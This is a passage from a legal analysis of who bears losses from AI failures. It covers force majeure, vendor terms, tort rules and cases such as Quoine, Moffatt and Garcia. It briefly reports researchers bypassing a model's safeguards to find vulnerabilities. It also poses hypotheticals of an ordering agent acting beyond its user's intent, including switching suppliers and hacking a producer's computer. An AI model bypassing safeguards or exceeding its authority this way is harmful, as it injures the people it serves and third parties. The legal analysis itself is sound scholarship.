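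A defendant in a negligence case benefits if the harm was unforeseeable, but in *Quoine* the unforeseeability of the breakdown helped the party that had profited from it. Quoine, whose system had failed, could not undo the trades. It might have avoided this with a better contract. It had posted a statement on its website reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but had not given users enough notice to make this part of their agreement.

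The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market, rather than what Boonen could have predicted. Boonen had shown what that was at 6.15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority considered his kind of test artificial, because the parties had chosen a method of trading that gave neither of them a final chance to check the terms.

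The majority's rule makes completed trades more certain, which is valuable when programs may resell what they buy almost immediately. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. But the rule depends on finding a person who decided how the program would respond. If a trading model had learned from past data to quote extreme prices in an empty market, nobody would have chosen the price of 10 bitcoin or had a reason for it. The model's developer might never have heard of the exchange, and the firm using the model might not know why it set that price.

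The trial judge had anticipated this problem and said that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the problem in systems that operate without human involvement, under the heading "Black Box Problem". Mance's test works better for learning systems, because a court can reconstruct the price and the market conditions without knowing why the program acted as it did.

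### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay him the difference, Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

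In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

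The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, and the tribunal did not ask whether Air Canada could have predicted this particular answer. That is consistent with the older cases on kinds of harm, since a customer given wrong fare information may lose money. But the decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. A company that could show thorough testing would have a better defence, at least to a negligence claim.

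### The United Nations rule on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, drafted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) for contracts that automated systems make or perform. The model law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and takes effect only where states enact it. A UNCITRAL working paper (2024) explains that it can be difficult to account for an autonomous system's actions or trace them to the will of a particular party, which had raised doubts about whether automated contracts were valid.

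Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to carry it out. Article 8 makes an exception, under which the other party cannot rely on an action, only if both of two conditions are met: the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, that the user did not expect it.

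If the wholesaler's agent orders 4,000 jars from the cheaper producer, the producer has no reason to think anything is wrong, so the wholesaler must honour the order even if it could not have expected the agent to change suppliers. If the agent orders four million jars for a small regional business, the producer probably should realise the order is a mistake. The rule is easier to apply to learning systems than the majority's test in *Quoine* because it does not require anyone to reconstruct a programmer's thoughts. It may still be difficult to apply when both sides use software, because a court must decide what a business should have known about an order none of its staff saw.

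### Force majeure and autonomous weapons

Scholars have written much less about force majeure for AI errors than about tort liability. One exception, *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023), considers whether a state could rely on force majeure if an autonomous weapon malfunctioned and attacked civilians. In international law, the defence requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation. A state cannot use the defence if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had assumed the risk.

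Albader argues that malfunctions are foreseeable in general, citing a semi-autonomous weapon that killed and wounded South African soldiers in 2007. Albader adds that hacking is a known danger, and that a malfunction is not beyond the control of a state that chose to deploy the weapon. Albader accepts that a state might sometimes prove material impossibility, for example if it could not regain control of a hijacked weapon, but argues that the defence would still fail because the state assumed the risk by deploying the weapon.

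The first part of this argument describes the event very broadly. Almost any machine can malfunction, so if that possibility made a failure foreseeable, almost no equipment failure would be unforeseeable. The point about assumed risk is stronger, but it rests partly on Albader's policy concern that states would otherwise escape responsibility whenever a weapon behaved unpredictably. The article also relies on fundamental rules of international law that no defence can override, and commercial contracts have no equivalent.

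The reasoning about control and assumed risk also applies to a supplier that chooses to run its service on an AI model. Unlike a state at war, the supplier can negotiate with the people an error might harm. A customer who agrees to a clause excusing model failures accepts at least part of the risk that Albader would place on whoever deployed the system.

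## AI failures and outages in commercial contracts, 2023 to 2026

A business that relies on AI may fail its customers because the AI produced a wrong output, the AI service stopped working, or a government order led the developer to withdraw the model. Commercial contracts often cover all three causes with the same general wording, although the causes differ greatly in who could have prevented the loss.

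Few negotiated contracts mention AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that AI-specific terms are "rarely appearing" in publicly filed agreements, based on a search of more than 670 technology services and development agreements signed since the beginning of 2023. If an AI system fails under a contract without such terms, the parties will have to argue about wording that nobody wrote with AI in mind. Searches of filed agreements miss the standard online terms on which many businesses buy AI. Those terms do mention AI, and they mostly protect the vendor.

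### The parts of a force majeure clause

*14. Force Majeure*, in the software supplier Georeport's standard terms, is a typical clause. Neither side is liable for a failure or delay caused by events beyond its reasonable control, such as natural disasters, war, strikes, pandemics, cyberattacks, government actions, utility outages, and failures of internet or telecommunications infrastructure. The affected party must notify the other "without undue delay" and make reasonable efforts to limit the impact. If the event lasts more than 30 consecutive days, either party may end the affected services.

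A party that relies on a force majeure clause must show that the clause covers the event, that it could not reasonably control the event, and that the event caused its failure to perform. It must also have given notice and tried to reduce the harm. English courts can be strict about notice. In *ADM v Inerco*, a dispute about Ukrainian corn, a ship could not load its cargo because Russian inspectors had stopped inspecting inbound vessels. Pinsent Masons' *Businesses should review force majeure provisions following High Court decision* explains that the court treated timely notice as a condition precedent, so a party that gives notice late can lose its excuse even if the event was genuine.

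The clause in that case also required the event to be unforeseeable, which the court took to mean that its probability was so remote as to be negligible. Few AI failures could pass that test, since AI users know that models make mistakes and online services go down. The Georeport clause does not contain the word "unforeseeable", so a party relying on it could avoid the test unless a court read the requirement into the clause.

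### Wrong outputs

A supplier's AI system might misprice an order or, like the food wholesaler's agent, mislabel a product. The Georeport clause does not list software errors, but its list gives only examples, so the supplier could still argue that the error was beyond its reasonable control. However, a court that followed *Kel Kim* would ask whether the error resembles the listed events, such as war or a power cut.

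The requirement that the event be beyond the supplier's control is a bigger obstacle to a force majeure claim. The supplier cannot predict every answer its AI will give, but it decides which model to use, what the model may do without approval and who checks the results. Similarly, a clerk's typing error is not force majeure for the employer, even though no manager controls every figure the clerk types.

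*AI Deliverables and Liability*, Morgan Lewis' guide to contracts for AI-assisted work, gives the example of a vendor whose AI coding tool introduces a security vulnerability. The customer will typically argue that this is no different from a human programmer's error. The law firm largely agrees, writing that a vendor should not avoid its obligations "simply because it used AI rather than personnel".

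Vendors reply that AI outputs are probabilistic and depend heavily on the customer's inputs. The first argument does not help them much, because they chose a tool they knew was unpredictable. The second is stronger, because a customer that supplies flawed data, or skips a review it had agreed to do, has helped to cause its own loss. Morgan Lewis would make the vendor responsible for producing work that meets the specification, and the customer responsible for its own data, later changes and use outside the agreed purpose. If the supermarket had sent the wholesaler a wrong ingredient list, the wholesaler would have a good defence to at least part of the claim, based on causation and without needing a force majeure clause.

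The duties to mitigate and to give notice also count against the supplier, because a person could often have caught the error with little effort and the supplier may not notice it for weeks. Between the two parties to the contract, the one that used the AI will therefore usually bear the loss.

It is harder to say who should bear the loss if the fault began with the model's developer. The wholesaler's agent changed producers after an update that the wholesaler had not made. Whether the update was beyond the wholesaler's control depends on whether a party "controls" the companies it relies on, and short clauses like Georeport's do not address this. Under the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, a party that engages someone else to perform part of the contract is excused only if both would qualify for an excuse. If a court treated the developer as such a person, a careless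 update would excuse neither company. Under a clause without that rule, the wholesaler has a better argument, but the wholesaler still has to explain why it used the new version for live orders without testing it.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

A supplier has a stronger case when an AI service is unavailable, because it cannot repair another company's servers. But it chose the service and may have been able to arrange a substitute.

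On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online failed, disrupting other Microsoft 365 office software, including Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. The outage reached 74 countries. CyberCube said that Microsoft had blamed a technical issue introduced during a network capacity upgrade, but Microsoft's preliminary report traced the failure to a July software update (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

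Microsoft (2026) gave a fuller account on 20 November. A hidden Windows defect, specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used, made the servers carrying its traffic stop responding under heavy load. On the day of the outage, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers would have coped with that combination.

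Constantin reports that Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem was worse on newer machines with more cores. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then failed in the same way. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Because the defect was several months old, engineers could not quickly reverse it with their normal tools and had to write a new update.

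Microsoft would struggle to call this force majeure, because it created the defect, planned the maintenance and chose the test machines. Its customers have a stronger force majeure argument against their own clients. An accounting firm, for example, might have missed a client's deadline because it could not send email or use Copilot. The firm had no control over the defect, and an email failure plausibly counts as a failure of "internet or telecommunications infrastructure". Copilot is harder to fit into that phrase, so if only Copilot had failed, the firm would have had to rely on the general wording about events beyond its control.

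The firm must still prove that the outage caused its delay. CyberCube put the severe disruption at about 18 hours and the whole event at roughly 38, so the outage could explain a document being a day late but not two weeks late. The client could also ask why nobody telephoned, used another email provider or did the work without Copilot. The outage might also make it difficult to give notice, because a contract may require notice by email. The firm would probably bear the loss if it had a reasonable workaround. Otherwise the client would bear it, and would have no contract with Microsoft under which to recover it.

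Estimates of the insured losses from the Microsoft outage vary widely. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports that CyberCube expected less than $100 million, with an upper limit of $350 million. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, and the broker Acrisure estimated $700 million. Law360's *Microsoft Outage Could Trigger New Biz Interruption Disputes* cites experts who expected as much as $500 million and warns of complex litigation over cover.

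The severe disruption lasted longer than the usual waiting period, unlike many businesses' CrowdStrike losses. But the longer outage increases insurance payments only if the policy covers accidental failures at outside providers. Philippides and Durman (2026), in *Business interruption in the age of AI*, warn that a cyber policy may cover only security breaches. The estimates exclude losses to businesses without suitable cover, so they do not measure the outage's total cost.

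### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model for general use on 9 June 2026. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the company received a US export-control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used national security powers to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to the models. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

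The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said less capable public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It complied with the controls but could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

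Georeport's list includes "government actions", so this event fits a typical clause better than a software defect does. The directive was also beyond Anthropic's control, at least in the ordinary sense, but it did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. A US customer with only American staff could argue that it lost access because Anthropic could not check nationality, and that a company releasing a powerful model should have been able to. Anthropic would answer that the order took effect at once and that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. That answer is convincing for the first few days but less so for the third week, unless Anthropic could show that a workable check would have taken longer to build or that officials would not have accepted one.

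Both sides could cite the partial return of Mythos 5. On 26 June the government approved access for a set of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Selective access was therefore possible before the controls ended, but it required official approval and involved far fewer users than Fable 5.

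If a clause also required the event to be unforeseeable, the result would depend on how broadly a court described the event. Anthropic had said at the launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to attempts to bypass its safeguards, so the discovery of a bypass was foreseeable. The government's response was harder to foresee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier AI model on national security grounds. A supplier could reasonably say it had not expected this if it signed a contract before June, but not if it signed in July, because the first directive made another one foreseeable.

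Anthropic may not have needed a force majeure defence against customers on its standard terms. The version of its *Commercial Terms of Service* online in late November 2026 allows Anthropic to suspend access if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving a customer, if serving the customer would materially increase its costs, or if a vendor withdraws something the service needs. In each case Anthropic "will have no liability" for the consequences. If the same wording applied in June, most of the argument about nationality checks would have been irrelevant, because the customer would have had to show that Anthropic's belief was unreasonable. A separate force majeure clause covers "circumstances beyond its reasonable control" without listing events or requiring notice.

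A company that had built Fable 5 into a product was in a weaker position towards its own customers, because other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, remained available and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. A business that could serve its customers with an older model on 8 June could probably have gone back to it. According to Greenberg Traurig, the suspension might particularly affect companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model. The firm also advised customers to check whether data-handling rules, validation procedures or promises to clients required a review before they switched, so some delay might still be excusable.

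The supplier would have the strongest case if the contract promised Fable 5 by name, because no substitute would then count as performance. Customers can avoid that result by specifying what the service must do and how well, according to an analysis by the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov that Terms.Law Radio broadcast in July. A supplier that had promised text generation to an agreed standard would have had to find another model.

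It is unclear whether anyone invoked force majeure over the suspension. Tokmakov describes arguments that customers and vendors could make, but names no company that made them. Anthropic's two statements and Greenberg Traurig's alert do not mention a force majeure notice either. This is weak evidence that nobody sent one, since companies rarely publish such notices and Anthropic's terms require arbitration of disputes. Many customers would also have had little loss to dispute because other models were available.

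### Oracle's notice

In September 2026, the software and cloud company Oracle gave a force majeure notice that concerned the construction of a data centre rather than an AI failure. Oracle is to be the main tenant of the centre, a large New Mexico development called Project Jupiter, which a unit of the asset manager Blue Owl is developing. Local officials had delayed permits for the project's power supply, according to *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (Rao, 2026).

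BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Oracle could not end the lease under any circumstances. The force majeure notice extends the period in which Oracle pays a lower development-stage rent, so Blue Owl would start collecting the higher rent later but would still collect it for the full planned period. Oracle said the same day that the project remained on schedule.

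A tenant cannot make officials issue a permit, but the same source said that the contract made Oracle responsible for securing power. If so, the dispute would resemble *Kel Kim*, where the tenant had promised to obtain something that third parties would not supply. The lease's wording could still favour Oracle, for instance if it listed delayed permits as force majeure.

No AI model had malfunctioned, and the same argument could have arisen over a steelworks. The notice is therefore weak evidence of how courts would treat an AI error. It shows, however, that companies use force majeure to reschedule payments as well as to escape contracts. This could matter to an AI customer that has committed to a minimum annual spend and cannot use the model for three weeks.

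### How AI vendors limit what they owe

Force majeure matters only if a party would otherwise be in breach, and AI developers often avoid breach by promising very little. The following table compares Anthropic's terms with an OpenAI services agreement from May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

| Term | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | "As is", with no promise of accurate outputs or uninterrupted service | The service will materially match its documentation; no promise of accurate outputs |
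| Excluded losses | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits | Largely the same, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and certain breaches |
| Cap on damages | Fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months | Amounts the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
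| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its inputs, or to use that breaks certain rules | Claims related to its applications, its content, or use that breaks the agreement |

Suppose a wholesaler pays $24,000 a year for the model behind its AI agent, and the agent's failure leaves it owing a supermarket $300,000 for two weeks of lost sales. To recover any of that under Anthropic's terms, the wholesaler would first have to show that Anthropic breached them. That would be difficult, because the terms make the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. Even with a breach, it could recover no more than $24,000, and it might recover nothing if an arbitrator classed the $300,000 as a consequential loss.

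Anthropic's damages exclusion applies "even if such damages were foreseeable" and even if the customer had warned of them. It replaces the second part of the rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale*, which allows recovery for unusual losses that both parties contemplated when they made the contract. Telling the developer about a particular deal would therefore not help a customer recover the losses if that deal fell through.

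Under their indemnities, both vendors would defend a customer against a claim that an output infringed someone's copyright, subject to exceptions, but neither promises to defend it against a claim by a shopper with a nut allergy. Under the OpenAI agreement, if the wholesaler had built its agent on OpenAI's models and the shopper sued OpenAI, the wholesaler might have to pay OpenAI's costs, because the claim would relate to the wholesaler's application.

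OpenAI's later terms keep a twelve-month cap and the exclusion of consequential loss, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. They also make fees non-refundable by default, so a customer that has paid in advance may not get its money back for the days an outage kept it from using the service.

The law firm Clifford Chance's commentary *Agentic AI* (2026) argues that software vendors' contracts suit predictable software under human control and leave customers exposed when agents act on their own. When an agent misprices a product or deletes a database, the customer mainly loses profits, data and business, the losses for which vendors most often exclude liability. The firm notes that some countries forbid companies from excluding certain liabilities, such as those for death or injury caused by negligence. It also warns that many contracts give customers no right to see an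 agent's logs. Without them, a wholesaler might be unable to prove whether the developer's update or the wholesaler's own settings caused an error.

The vendors' position is easier to defend than that criticism suggests when the risk depends on how the output is used. A developer that charges a few cents for a task does not know whether the output will go into a birthday card or onto an allergen label, so only the user can decide how much checking it needs. Morgan Lewis similarly warns against turning a vendor into an insurer of decisions it cannot control. This reasoning does not cover faults that only the developer could have found, such as a defective update that changes how thousands of customers' agents behave. A cap of one year's fees gives the developer little contractual reason to look for such faults.

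Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, they increasingly ask for testing obligations, measurable accuracy standards and required human review at set points. The firm suggests keeping ordinary defects under the general liability cap, with correction as the first remedy, and setting higher caps for particular risks such as data protection.

### A clause for the food wholesaler

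The wholesaler and the supermarket could deal with AI failures expressly in their supply contract. A short clause might read:

1. A party is not liable for late or failed performance to the extent that a Model Outage or Model Withdrawal causes it, whether or not anyone could have foreseen that event.
2. A Model Outage is a failure, lasting more than 12 hours, of an AI service that another company runs. A Model Withdrawal is a developer's removal of an AI model in response to a government order, even if the order did not require removal for every user.
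3. Paragraph 1 does not apply to any part of the contract that the party could have performed, at reasonable cost, with another model or its own staff.
4. Paragraph 1 never applies to a wrong output or action of an AI system that a party uses. As between the parties, that output or action is the party's own, even if a developer's update caused it.
5. The affected party must telephone the other within 24 hours of learning of the event. If it is late, it must pay for any loss that prompt notice would have avoided.
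6. If the event lasts more than ten days, either party may cancel the affected orders without charge.

Paragraph 1 makes foreseeability irrelevant, so the wholesaler would not lose its excuse just because the Fable 5 suspension has made another withdrawal foreseeable. The words "to the extent" limit the excuse to the delay the event caused. A wholesaler already a week behind when the model went down would still be liable for that week.

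The definitions in paragraph 2 exclude brief interruptions, which a food business can usually absorb, and outages of the wholesaler's own systems. The last part of the paragraph addresses the problem American customers faced in June, when the developer withdrew more than the order required. Under paragraph 3, the supermarket bears that risk only if the wholesaler has no reasonable substitute. In practice, the wholesaler would need staff who still know how to place orders by hand.

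Under paragraph 4, the wholesaler pays for the mislabelled sauce. It could realistically ask for a cap on what it owes for the supermarket's lost sales, and it may need one because it would be liable to the supermarket for losses that it could not recover from the developer. Terms.Law Radio recommends checking for this mismatch by comparing the promises a company makes to customers with its rights against suppliers. The wholesaler might prefer to list AI errors as force majeure, but a supermarket is unlikely to accept a supplier that disclaims its own allergen labels, and the disclaimer would not bind the shopper anyway.

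Paragraph 5 requires notice by telephone because the event may have disabled email. If the wholesaler gives notice late, it must pay for the resulting harm but keeps its excuse, which it might lose if notice were a condition precedent. Paragraph 6 applies whether or not anyone was at fault, and lets the supermarket buy its curry sauce elsewhere. The ten-day period is a commercial choice. It would have allowed either side to cancel during the Fable 5 suspension but not during the Microsoft outage. A seller of fresh food would want a much shorter period.

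## Liability law on unforeseeable AI behaviour since 2024

A contract decides who bears the loss from an AI failure only between the parties who signed it. Most people injured by an AI system, like the shopper who ate the mislabelled curry sauce, must sue in tort. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) notes that companies often reply that they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. California, a panel of English lawyers and the European Union have since addressed how far that reply can help a defendant, but none of them has removed foreseeability from the law altogether.

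### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, created by the bill AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from asserting as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section preserves every other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and defendants may still present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

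An earlier draft lacked these exceptions. In spring 2025 the trade group TechNet objected that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so risked imposing strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) replied that the bill only removed "a theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California. But TechNet's reading was reasonable, because the Assembly's judiciary committee, quoted in the same analysis, expected defendants to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably and called this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose".

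Senate amendments then removed the opposition to the bill, according to *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors. Because the final text expressly protects evidence of foreseeability, a court has little reason to adopt the judiciary committee's broader aim.

A defendant such as the food wholesaler now cannot argue that its agent, rather than the company, chose the cheaper producer. It can still argue that no reasonable business would have foreseen an allergic reaction, although that would almost certainly fail. It can also try to show that it took proper care, or that the model's developer or the cheaper producer shares the blame.

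The Children's Advocacy Institute compares AI companies to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog. Under traditional common law, however, an owner could often escape liability if the dog had never shown signs of being dangerous. California has abolished that rule for dog bites, but an AI developer can still argue that no test or incident had revealed the type of behaviour at issue.

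AB 316 is less clear about Scherer's concern that a court might treat what a model learns after release as a superseding cause. That argument relies partly on the AI's autonomy, which the statute excludes as a defence, and partly on unforeseeability, which it allows. Courts could most naturally resolve this by admitting evidence that nobody could have expected the behaviour, without treating the AI's autonomy as a defence in itself.

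AB 316 also affects how a jury divides fault. In a California negligence case, each defendant generally pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury awarded the shopper $200,000 for pain and suffering and could assign half the fault to the AI, she would lose $100,000, because software cannot pay damages. The statute mentions only the fault of a "person or entity", so the jury could assign a share to the developer but not to its model.

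### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English courts do not appear to have applied negligence law to an AI failure yet, according to a legal statement on AI harms quoted in the Law Gazette. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued the statement on 7 July 2026 to explain how existing law would apply to harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

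The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary, calls this "deceptively simple and all-encompassing". The definition rests on autonomy, which causes the legal difficulty because an autonomous system's outputs may be hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning may be opaque, and its user may have limited control over the results.

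The taskforce considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The test in *The Wagon Mound* is whether the kind of damage was foreseeable. The taskforce is considering an earlier step, whether the AI's act broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. The two tests usually lead to the same result, but they could differ if the wholesaler's agent broke into a producer's computer to get a recipe. Damage to a business is a familiar kind of harm, but a court might not think a buyer of ordering software should have expected it to hack anyone. That argument will become harder to make as more agents do such things.

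Pinsent Masons infers in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* that developers of more autonomous systems are more likely to be liable. According to A&O Shearman, however, the taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous agents without developing the existing rules. A developer has more reason to expect surprising behaviour from a more autonomous system, but any particular surprise is harder to trace to something the developer did wrong.

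Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that careless users and makers of narrow applications are more exposed to liability than makers of general-purpose models. A company that sells software for reading medical scans knows who will use it and what harm a mistake could cause. It may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely and that radiologists would find them hard to spot. The developer of the underlying model cannot foresee every use of it. Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, which discusses the draft statement, adds that these developers are unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses that companies further down the supply chain failed to test.

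This reasoning, like the vendors' case for limiting what they owe under their contracts, is weaker when the fault lies in the model itself. The taskforce thinks a company is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has actively issued updates to reduce risks of harm, which helps claimants somewhat. The developer whose update changed the wholesaler's agent might therefore owe a duty that it would not have owed if it had never updated the model after selling it. A&O Shearman acknowledges that this could discourage useful updates, but argues that withholding them would create greater legal risks.

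Hospitals and employers owe certain duties that they cannot delegate, so they can be liable even if they were not careless. For example, a National Health Service trust that took every reasonable precaution could still be liable to a patient for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for its employees' torts, does not apply to an AI because an AI is not a legal person.

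A developer is unlikely to be liable for criminals' misuse of its AI unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse when it should have. The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable for stabbings. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because one model can do far more damage than one knife. A developer whose own tests have shown that a model can carry out cyberattacks would also find it harder to deny that the danger was obvious.

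The taskforce expects missing records to count against defendants, because a court may draw inferences in the victim's favour if a company did not keep an agent's logs. Strict liability helps victims less, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing that limit. Parliament has already legislated separately for self-driving vehicles in a 2024 act. According to a policy brief from the think tank interface, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable under that act for how the vehicle drives itself.

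### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for injury caused by its defective product, even without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

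The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they judge whether it is defective. Under its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Karnow had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about learning systems.

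Manufacturers can still avoid liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts consider the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. The 1985 directive contained a similar defence, and in 1997 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice suggested that European manufacturers might not be expected to find research that a scientist in Manchuria had published only in a local Chinese journal. Most research on the failures of language models is in English and free online, so manufacturers probably could not excuse missing it on the same grounds.

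The old defence depended on what people could have known when the product went on the market, but the new one also covers the time the product stays under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and updates it every few weeks keeps control for as long as it offers the service. If researchers discover a dangerous flaw in March, the developer cannot defend itself in June by pointing to what could have been known when it released the model the previous autumn.

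An English case on the older rules, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), suggests that knowing of a general risk is enough to rule out the defence. In that case, 114 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The authorities had known that some donated blood carried the virus, but for a time nobody could tell which bags were infected. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence was still unavailable because the risk was known. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its models sometimes invent facts could not use the defence on the ground that it was unable to predict which answer would be wrong. It would have a better argument if nobody had seen that type of behaviour before.

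The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or its causal link to the harm is likely.

The rules protect individuals against death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so they would not cover the supermarket's lost sales. If the shopper lived in France, the AI would hardly matter, because undeclared cashews make the sauce itself a defective product and a company that puts its brand on the jar counts as a manufacturer.

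The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary* explains that the directive would have governed fault-based claims, whatever the AI system's level of risk. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant who blames a biased hiring tool must therefore still rely largely on national law, which may give a defendant more room to argue that the error was unforeseeable.

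### Rulings on chatbots and driver assistance

American courts have issued few rulings on AI and foreseeability, and most concern whether a case can proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother in Florida blamed a companion chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go forward. Florida law imposes a duty of care on those whose activities create a foreseeable zone of risk, and the judge found that the mother had alleged enough to establish such a duty. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company should have foreseen the death.

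OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia the same month as the *Garcia* ruling. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the judge rejected his argument that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it could make mistakes. She reasoned that such a rule would amount to strict liability. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and Walters had not shown what more a careful company would have done.

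The two rulings are compatible. The risk to a vulnerable teenager may be foreseeable enough to require precautions, but a victim who points only to the AI's general tendency to make mistakes has not shown that the company was careless.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and pressing the accelerator while he reached for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The jury assigned him the other 67% of the responsibility but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Driver distraction is one of the most predictable dangers of a system that does much of the driving, and federal accident investigators had already urged carmakers to guard against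 it.

In February 2025, however, a Florida appeals court refused to let the family in another fatal Autopilot case seek punitive damages from Tesla, partly because the design met industry and regulatory standards and Tesla had warned drivers about Autopilot's limits. Knowing about a danger does not necessarily show the extreme disregard for safety that punitive damages require.

### Lawsuits that cite companies' own knowledge

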